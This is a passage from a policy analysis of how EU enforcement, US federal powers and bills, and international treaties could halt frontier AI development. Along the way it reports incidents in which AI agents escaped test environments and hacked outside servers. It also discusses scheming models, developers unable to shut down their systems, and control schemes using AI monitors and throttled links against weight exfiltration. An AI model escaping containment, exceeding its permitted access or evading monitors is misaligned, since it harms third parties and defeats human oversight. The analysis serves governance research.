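The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. As a share of turnover, the EU maximum is at least 15 times California's maximum for one violation.

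A fine may cost a company less than obeying an order to withdraw its model. Suppose a company earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and half of that depends on one model. Withdrawing the model for a year would cost 10% of its revenue, while the maximum fine is 3%. The company would have a reason to obey only if the Commission fined it repeatedly or if it feared how its customers and other regulators would react.

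Formal proceedings may also be too slow for AI. Christoph compares the Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI company might release several new models in that time. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

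A case can end sooner if the company offers commitments to mitigate the risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could work well for a known fault, such as poor isolation during tests. It is less suitable when nobody knows which safeguard would be enough, because the Commission would be closing the case when the company had promised only to try.

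### A model that stays inside the company

Anthropic kept Model 2 for internal use, and the Act's duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Whether they also apply to a model used only internally depends on how broadly one reads "placing on the market".

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market without selling it, for instance by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission (2024) had earlier indicated that an exception for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk. If Anthropic used Model 2 to monitor a product that Europeans buy, the Commission would have a good argument that the Act applied.

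The argument is weaker for a model that only helps to design its successor, because that work may not be essential to a product that customers already have. The 2024 answer concerned models that a company builds into its own systems and offers to others. It also relied on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. A company in California could reasonably argue that a model no customer has used, directly or through another product, isn't on the European market.

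Even if the Commission won that dispute, its strongest powers would achieve little. It can restrict a model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall the model, but Article 93 gives it no explicit power to stop training or internal use. To limit internal use, the Commission would have to describe the limit as a mitigation measure, and would first need an evaluation that justified it.

The Code covers more of this activity, since signatories promise to make decisions about development and use as well as sale. But its main deadline for a full risk assessment is just before a model goes on the market. Earlier in development, companies may rely on lighter tests at points they choose. A model that never goes on sale might therefore never reach that deadline.

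### Testing and the research exemption

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that Article 2(8) also puts such models outside the law's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't act against OpenAI or Anthropic for what their models did during tests.

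The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, because a university shouldn't have to complete a full systemic-risk assessment before trying out an idea. But a test environment protects outsiders only if it contains the model. A model that breaks into a real company's servers during a test does the same damage as one that does so after it is on the market.

The Commission also has a textual argument, because Article 55 explicitly covers risks from the *development* of models with systemic risk. If everything before release were exempt, that word would cover only development that continues after release, or earlier development of a model the company later sells. The companies could argue that this is what it means. The Code's signatories accepted a broader view, since it calls for appropriate measures during development before a model goes on the market, but a voluntary code can't extend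 the Act.

Whether the exemption applies to the Hugging Face incident could depend on which model is at issue. The argument for the exemption is strongest for the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public by 9 July, a day after the agents started exchanging messages. Once a model is on the market, its developer can no longer claim to be testing it before placing it there. The Commission would therefore have a stronger case if it focused on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model ran few of the agents.

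If courts interpret the exemption broadly, a developer could reduce its legal exposure by testing dangerous abilities only on models it hasn't released. It would still have to assess a model before selling it, but the riskiest experiments would happen where the Commission has the least power. Legislators could close this gap by keeping the exemption for isolated research and removing it once a model reaches outside systems without permission.

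### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 31 July, two days before the new powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents (Foo, Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

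Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, said on 14 October that the Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models ran in environments they couldn't break out of. She didn't name the companies in that speech, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. It also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

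On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

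Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To fine a company on that basis, the Commission would have to show that the Act applied to the research, that the company's assessment didn't meet the requirements of Article 55, and that the company was at least negligent. It wouldn't have to show that the company's overall risk was unacceptable. The cases could therefore end with a large fine and better isolation, without settling what should happen to a developer that has done its best and still can't show that its model is safe.

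### Whether Europe could halt the frontier

The Commission could create a de facto moratorium within the EU by evaluating frontier models one at a time and asking each developer to withdraw them. As of December 2026, this is very unlikely. Restricting one model after a serious incident is much more plausible, especially if its developer has already refused to fix a specific problem.

Even a complete withdrawal would cover only the European market. Developers could still train models in the United States, use them internally and sell them elsewhere. Europeans would lose the products but remain exposed to misaligned models and to attackers in other countries. The lost revenue might slow the companies somewhat, but the withdrawal would protect Europeans much better if the United States acted too.

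Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU's data protection board and its fundamental rights agency have called for strong enforcement, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the AI Office. The summer's incidents also gave the Commission a much better reason to use its powers than a missing document would have.

Staffing may be the most immediate limit. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. In May, Christoph described the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cited a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A regulator with too few experts will struggle to produce the evaluations it needs before it can request mitigation.

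American pressure is another obstacle. The Next Web reported that Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Withdrawing every leading American model would provoke a far larger dispute and deprive European businesses of tools they use. It would also come at a time when international AI meetings have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS.

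European defenders want access to these models as well. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June. During that dispute, a Commission spokesperson told IAPP that the AI Office would, if necessary, get access using the powers it would gain in August. The Commission could use the same powers to ask every signatory for the acceptance criteria and test results behind its latest release. If none could justify its decision to proceed, the Commission would have evidence of an industry-wide failure before deciding whether to withdraw any models.

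## What the United States government can do now

The US federal government, unlike the European Commission, has no law written for AI models that it can act under. Even so, in June it used export controls to get Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. How far it could go against a whole industry depends on laws Congress wrote for other purposes.

### Present powers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that sets up voluntary testing of AI models before release. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's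 *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That rules out an "FDA for AI", to which some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release if the developer does badly in the tests or declines to take part. It also doesn't cover models that are weak at hacking but might be scheming or could help someone build a pathogen.

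However, the order leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. Mondaq therefore suspects that taking part is close to mandatory in practice, since a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its directive.

Export controls let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to technology on national security grounds, even inside the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency action. Commerce could restrict a model because nobody had shown it to be safe, without proving that it would cause a catastrophe, as long as it could present that doubt as a security concern. But a developer could keep selling the model to Americans if it could check its users' nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June, and could keep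 using the model internally if it excluded its foreign staff.

Consumer protection law gives the government less power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. To call a release unfair, the FTC has to show that the release causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, so showing that its safety is unproven isn't enough. Deception is easier to establish, because a company needs a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products. The FTC could pursue a developer that advertised a model as safe without evidence, but the developer could respond by deleting the claim, and a company that openly published a 2% chance of catastrophe would not be deceiving anyone about the risk.

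Only export controls could therefore stop a model whose safety is merely unproven, and they would stop it for only some of its users.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's commitment to host embedded evaluators. The accord carries no penalties, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law, though it may lose goodwill.

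*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI (superintelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet this deadline. If they do, the auditors could establish that no developer can show adequate safety. That would be valuable, but the government would then have to fall back on export controls or persuasion.

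On the day of the accord, one senator's objection stopped a bill that would have made federal review mandatory. The Senate can skip its normal procedure and pass a bill immediately if no senator objects, so the failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill.

Earlier that month, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Under a bill that the two senators introduced in 2025, nobody could deploy a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in a federal evaluation programme and handing over whatever officials requested, including the weights (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The core rule requires developers to take part but apparently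 not to pass, so every developer could do badly and still release its model.

### Four proposals before Congress

The main proposals in December 2026 differ most in whether someone has to show that a model is dangerous before the government can stop it.

| Proposal | What can trigger a halt | Who decides | Burden of proof | If every developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | On the Secretary | Models stay in use unless the Secretary finds an imminent risk |
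| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval for a release | A regulator in the Commerce Department | In effect, on the developer | No new releases |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Secretary of Commerce | On the developer to meet the standards; the Secretary judges the danger | New deployments could stop, but most rules start after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal court | On the Commerce Department | Models stay in use unless Commerce wins in court |

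Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the **FRONTIER Act** in the House in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a system in which the Commerce Department would license private assessors called independent verification organisations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

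The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the July version defines as one at which the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk. This is much looser than a fixed limit, since a model with a 2% chance of catastrophe would fail a 0.25% limit regardless of its benefits but could pass under FRONTIER if the assessor expected it to cure enough diseases.

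Failing the assessment wouldn't by itself stop a model. The assessor would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an *imminent* catastrophic risk, and would then have 72 hours to do so. The Secretary could then suspend development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

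These limits make sense for an emergency, but not for a long period in which nobody can demonstrate safety. To halt one developer for four years, the length of Greenblatt's forecast, the Secretary would need a provisional order followed by 16 final ones. Halting five developers would take 80 final orders, each based on a finding that the danger is imminent.

The July version would also let regulators raise the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. Training keeps getting more efficient, so the threshold would need to fall over time to keep covering equally capable models.

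Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three under discussion and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the **MONITOR Act** on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so it is the closest of the four bills to an affirmative safety requirement. If the regulator approved no releases, developers could still train models and use them internally. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The bill would rely on independent verifiers instead of having the government test models directly.

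Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

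In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Republican, says that companies building the most powerful systems "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". This is fairly close to placing the burden of proof on developers. How strict the rule would be depends on standards that officials would write later.

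Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how many resources they put into developing them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be especially useful if every developer failed to demonstrate adequate safety, because CAISI could use them without deciding whether a particular model was safe.

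Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028, four months before Greenblatt's period ends. Until then, the government could issue emergency orders, but Jacobs describes these as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so uncertainty about a model's safety would not be enough to justify one.

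Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the danger justifying a blocking order would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

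Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated research. But the draft doesn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

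Under this draft, a court couldn't block a model just because its developer had failed to make a safety case. If the evidence suggested an alarming 5% chance that the model was scheming and would act at some unknown time, a judge could still reasonably find that the danger wasn't imminent.

Both Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER's July version could also take away power that the government already has. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. FRONTIER would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Either provision might stop Commerce from using export controls as it did in June.

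Anthropic told lawmakers that it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." It also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, addresses Perez's finding that developers can't always stop their own systems. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

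### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's draft, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles:

1. requirements to assess risks;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

The first two items on the list resemble what companies already do voluntarily and what the states partly require. The last two would restrict development itself, as Amodei's proposed waiting period would. Of the bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act matches the list best, because it includes embedded evaluators and limits on growth.

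In a June essay covered by Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei had already called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The October draft is hard to reconcile with his essays from before and after it. Hashim sees it as the work of a company trying to protect itself after being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". Legislators should probably give more weight to the principles, but they should ask Anthropic for bill text that carries them out.

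### The case against approval

Anthropic's fear of arbitrary decisions is also the best argument against requiring approval. A company can answer the government's evidence that a model is dangerous, but if the company has to prove its model is safe, an official can refuse just by saying the evidence isn't convincing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, concedes that nobody can yet say when testers have done enough to call a system safe. That uncertainty gives officials more freedom to reward friends and punish critics.

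The danger of political favouritism is greatest if every developer fails the safety test, because the evidence would then justify stopping any company the regulator chose. The regulator might grant a waiver to a developer that donated to the president's party, or demand that a company change its chatbot's political answers in return for permission. Favouritism would be hard to prove in court because the refused company would have failed the test.

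Requiring approval also tends to protect large firms. A safety case that cost $50 million would be 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion, but 25% of the budget of one that spends $200 million. Refusing every new model would protect incumbents further, because they could keep selling models approved earlier while newcomers had nothing to sell. Exempting small developers, as FRONTIER does with its assessments, spares them the cost but would miss a small company that found a much more efficient way to train a dangerous model.

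There is also a security objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A regulator that required developers to hand over their weights would give thieves another place to steal them from.

These are good reasons to design an approval rule carefully, but officials already have a lot of discretion. They used it in June without a published standard, and companies that decline voluntary testing have reason to fear what officials might do next. A statute could require written reasons, equal treatment and a public record of every waiver. The July version of FRONTIER requires each emergency order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must send the order to Congress. Approval rules could include the same requirements. These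 requirements wouldn't stop a determined president from abusing the process, but they would make abuse easier to prove.

It would also help if the people who test models didn't depend on developers for business. The Washington Examiner piece argues for licensed private verifiers because they would draw money and talent into a science that barely exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. Government assessment seems better for so few companies, provided that CAISI gets the staff to do it.

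### Can any of this pass?

A large majority of Americans favour regulating AI. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's November comparison of surveys cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac has also found that 91% want safety guardrails and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

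But "guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety framework to a halt, so the 91% doesn't show support for any particular bill. These polls also don't measure whether people would accept losing a product they use because its developer couldn't prove it safe.

Congress has moved much more slowly than the public. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Around the same time, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. Even with Democrats in control from January, a bill will normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature.

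Both parties and the AI companies fear losing to China. Trump opens his order by praising American leadership in AI and refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Amodei supports slowing down but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This fear is a weaker objection to an emergency power over one model than to an approval rule that could stop all American developers at once.

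OpenAI's blueprint for legislation includes a mandatory federal evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator couldn't block the model. The developer could also go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. So if all five developers' models failed the evaluation, the developers could still release them. Anthropic's principles go further, but its draft bill would require a court order to block a release.

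Much of the industry cares more about pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. The tech trade group CCIA wants a single national rulebook, but companies lost that fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). FRONTIER's July version would have overridden new state requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A September Senate draft combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of the three latest bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

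That shift protects the states' rules, but it also removes the main benefit the industry hoped to get from a federal law. Congress could offer a narrow override of state rules in exchange for a strong federal power to stop models. This would be a poor bargain if the federal power covered only imminent danger, because states could not then act when no developer can show adequate safety.

An emergency power is the most likely of these measures to pass, because bills with sponsors from both parties have included it and it would leave most products alone. Mandatory approval before release is much less likely to pass while Trump is president. Congress could prepare for the possibility that no developer can demonstrate adequate safety, with less political opposition, by adding a second ground for FRONTIER's orders. This would let the Secretary restrict models above a stated capability if no large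 developer had received a favourable safety assessment within a year. Companies would resist the clause, but it would not take any product off the market on the day the law passed.

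## An international pause or slowdown

A government that refuses permission to every developer stops only the ones in its own country. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected a developer in a third country to catch up in a couple of years.

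AI work can also move abroad. A company can rent chips in another country over the internet, which is why the US Commerce Department acted in November to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American developer under a training ban could also try to rent chips overseas. Congress could forbid that, but it couldn't easily stop researchers from taking jobs in other countries.

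Greenblatt gave developers less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases within four years, so a pause of six months or even two years would probably end before anyone had one. A long enough halt needs the United States and China to take part, as well as some means of dealing with everyone else.

### Four designs

The countries involved would have to agree on what the halt covers, what triggers it, how long it lasts, how they verify each other's compliance, what happens to violators, and what conditions must be met before development restarts. These choices affect one another. A ban on large training runs requires inspectors in data centres, while a ban on research also requires a way to find out what scientists are working on. Hidden chips that would be dangerous during a long halt can be tolerated during a short one.

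An early design involved companies instead of countries. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and deploying it, restrict access to similar models and stop publishing related research. The developer or a third party would notify rival developers, who would take the same steps with their own similar models. This could work as a voluntary practice, a contract between companies, a service run by one shared auditor, or a law. Competitors who agree to hold back products may violate antitrust law, so Alaga and Schuett thought sending the notices through a third party might help.

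In this scheme, the pause begins when one company can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, and it ends when the developers have taken adequate precautions. If no developer can demonstrate that it has done so, the pause would have no natural end, and a voluntary agreement between companies probably wouldn't survive an open-ended pause.

MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement.

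The AI Futures Project published a third design, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls its recommended course Plan A. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Plan A begins with a complete but temporary stop to new training. The two countries declare their computing infrastructure and negotiate a system of joint monitoring. Training then resumes under a capability cap that they raise together. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the countries would stop raising the cap in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and spend years using those systems to work on alignment. Alexander wrote some of the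 text of Plan A but speaks only for himself.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "compute pause button" that any of these agreements could use. It would combine chips that block computation beyond a fixed number of operations, a global registry of who owns which chips, and legal controls on production and export. The paper gives 10²⁵ operations as an example of a first limit. It acknowledges that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

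| Design | What stops | What starts the halt | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | The failed model, similar models and related publications | One model fails a dangerous-capability test | Developers have analysed the danger, taken adequate precautions and reached set safety thresholds |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The treaty takes effect | A mature science of alignment, and strong controls on misuse |
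| Plan A | All new training at first, then training above a shared cap | A deal between the United States and China | Joint monitoring works; the two countries then raise the cap together |
| Compute pause button | Training above a set amount of compute | A run would exceed the limit | Governments raise the limit |

### How safe is safe enough to restart

MIRI's researchers suggest conditions that concern the whole field instead of one company's model. Alignment researchers would need a multi-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and would have to agree on which methods work for superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI's researchers expect this could take decades.

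These conditions are harder to meet with well-crafted documents than a safety case requirement is, because they require a record built up over years. But they are vague about who decides that a consensus exists. If both members of the council had to agree, either could prolong the halt by saying it wasn't convinced, even for reasons unrelated to safety.

Plan A requires much less before the first restart, because the two countries only need to be able to watch each other. As capability rises, the plan depends on a control argument. The AI systems would run in guarded data centres, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor them. Alexander writes that the network connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades.

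That last safeguard may be hard to combine with selling access to the models. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a connection that would need 20 years to carry them can send about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words. That may be enough for a research site that sends out short reports, but a data centre with millions of customers needs far more. Its operators would have to rely on checking outgoing data, which is a weaker defence against a capable model.

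Governments that can pause AI development also need a way to decide when to resume it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the compute limit when developers learn to reach the same performance with less, but such efficiency gains are a reason to lower the limit. Governments would still need a test of safety to decide when to raise it.

Countries that agree to a halt should write their test for restarting development into the agreement before the halt begins, because once development has stopped, the country that was ahead will want an easy test and the country that was behind may want a hard one. If they later restart without meeting the test, they should record that as a waiver, as a national regulator would. Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes "red-lighting" (halting progress) from "green-lighting" (approving further steps) and thinks it is possible to agree on the first and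 postpone the second. But Carlsmith warns that the postponed questions could become urgent quickly if the halt can't hold for long.

### Counting chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China could be required to sell only to licensed customers, with American and Chinese inspectors checking the deliveries. Sales records would help inspectors trace chips sold earlier. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide.

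Using a model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. But its *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says that team members had different intuitions about them.

Once inspectors find a chip, they also have to know whether it is training a new model or running a finished one. Plan A relies on monitoring equipment that Alexander says would take one or two years to get ready. One of the first tasks is to modify existing chips so that they can only run finished models. *Plan A*, the project's list of further work, says that parts of this are under way but more is needed. Until the equipment is ready, inspectors would need regular physical access, and both countries would worry about losing secrets to them.

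A treaty proposed by MIRI's researchers would let people keep up to 16 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. But they would take only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which a run requires approval, so small training runs would be easy to hide.

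A government could hide much more. If a country owned a million such chips and concealed 1.5% of them, the 15,000 hidden chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about two days and 10²⁶ in a little over six months. A secret project could therefore easily break MIRI's limit. The AI Futures Project argues only that such a project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little compute for research. That estimate is reassuring for a ten-year slowdown, but not for a halt lasting several decades.

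### Ideas are harder to inspect

Hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve, because reaching a given capability takes less compute. MIRI's researchers use an older estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year, while Epoch AI's newer estimate, used in the discussion of capability caps, is sixfold. After five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the older rate, or 7.8 × 10²⁷ at the newer one. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

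The designs respond to this in nearly opposite ways. The draft treaty bans the research. Its drafters think a ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Inspectors could interview these people and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Plan A would make frontier developers publish their algorithms while keeping the weights secret. Each government could then see what the other's companies were doing, and no company could secretly build a dangerous advantage. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the plan's explanation that if one side dislikes something, the two sides will talk about it "and perhaps agree to ban it".

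A commenter on the project's announcement objected that publication might spread a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter preferred to let only vetted researchers see such work and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the method and could use it in secret. Neither publication nor restricted access is safe if someone discovers such a method, so a long halt probably needs some limits on the research itself. Such limits would also do harm. Kokotajlo's team is reluctant to restrict what researchers may say to one another, partly because the public needs open discussion to judge AI's risks.

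### Catching and punishing a cheat

A secret project could be exposed in several ways, so no single inspection has to catch it. Its managers would have to divert chips without leaving a gap in the sales records, power them without attracting attention, recruit scarce specialists and keep them quiet. If the project employs 500 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. The chances aren't independent in practice, and a state can lower them all at once by threatening people's families. Still, a large project is much harder to keep secret than a small one.

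A discrepancy could be an accounting error or the first sign of cheating, so an agreement should let either side demand a quick inspection without proving its suspicion. It should also state what happens if the other side refuses, because a refusal may be the only evidence of cheating.

MIRI's researchers would start with diplomacy, sanctions and controls on chip exports, and could escalate to disrupting the AI project itself. They recognise that detection does little to stop a country that openly leaves the agreement. Such a country could resume AI development quickly if it still had its chips. If every country had dismantled its chips and chip factories, resuming might take a decade or more, but dismantling them would also prevent everyone from using today's AI.

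The AI Futures Project proposes that China build its new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, so that each rival could easily reach the other's computers. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips rather than let the other seize them. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

This would punish a country for leaving, but the plan also involves building many more data centres. If one side kept its chips after the agreement collapsed, the race could resume faster than if nobody had built the data centres. Larsen, one of the project's researchers, concludes that building them is a good idea only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both the verification and the destruction are reliable. Reliable destruction seems the least likely of these conditions to be met, since a government would have to destroy some of its most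 valuable property during an international crisis.

### How large the American lead is

Opponents of a pause often say it would give China the lead, while some supporters say the United States is far enough ahead to stop for a while. The evidence on the US lead differs depending on whether one measures chips or models.

The United States is far ahead of China in chips. Parrack estimates that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips.

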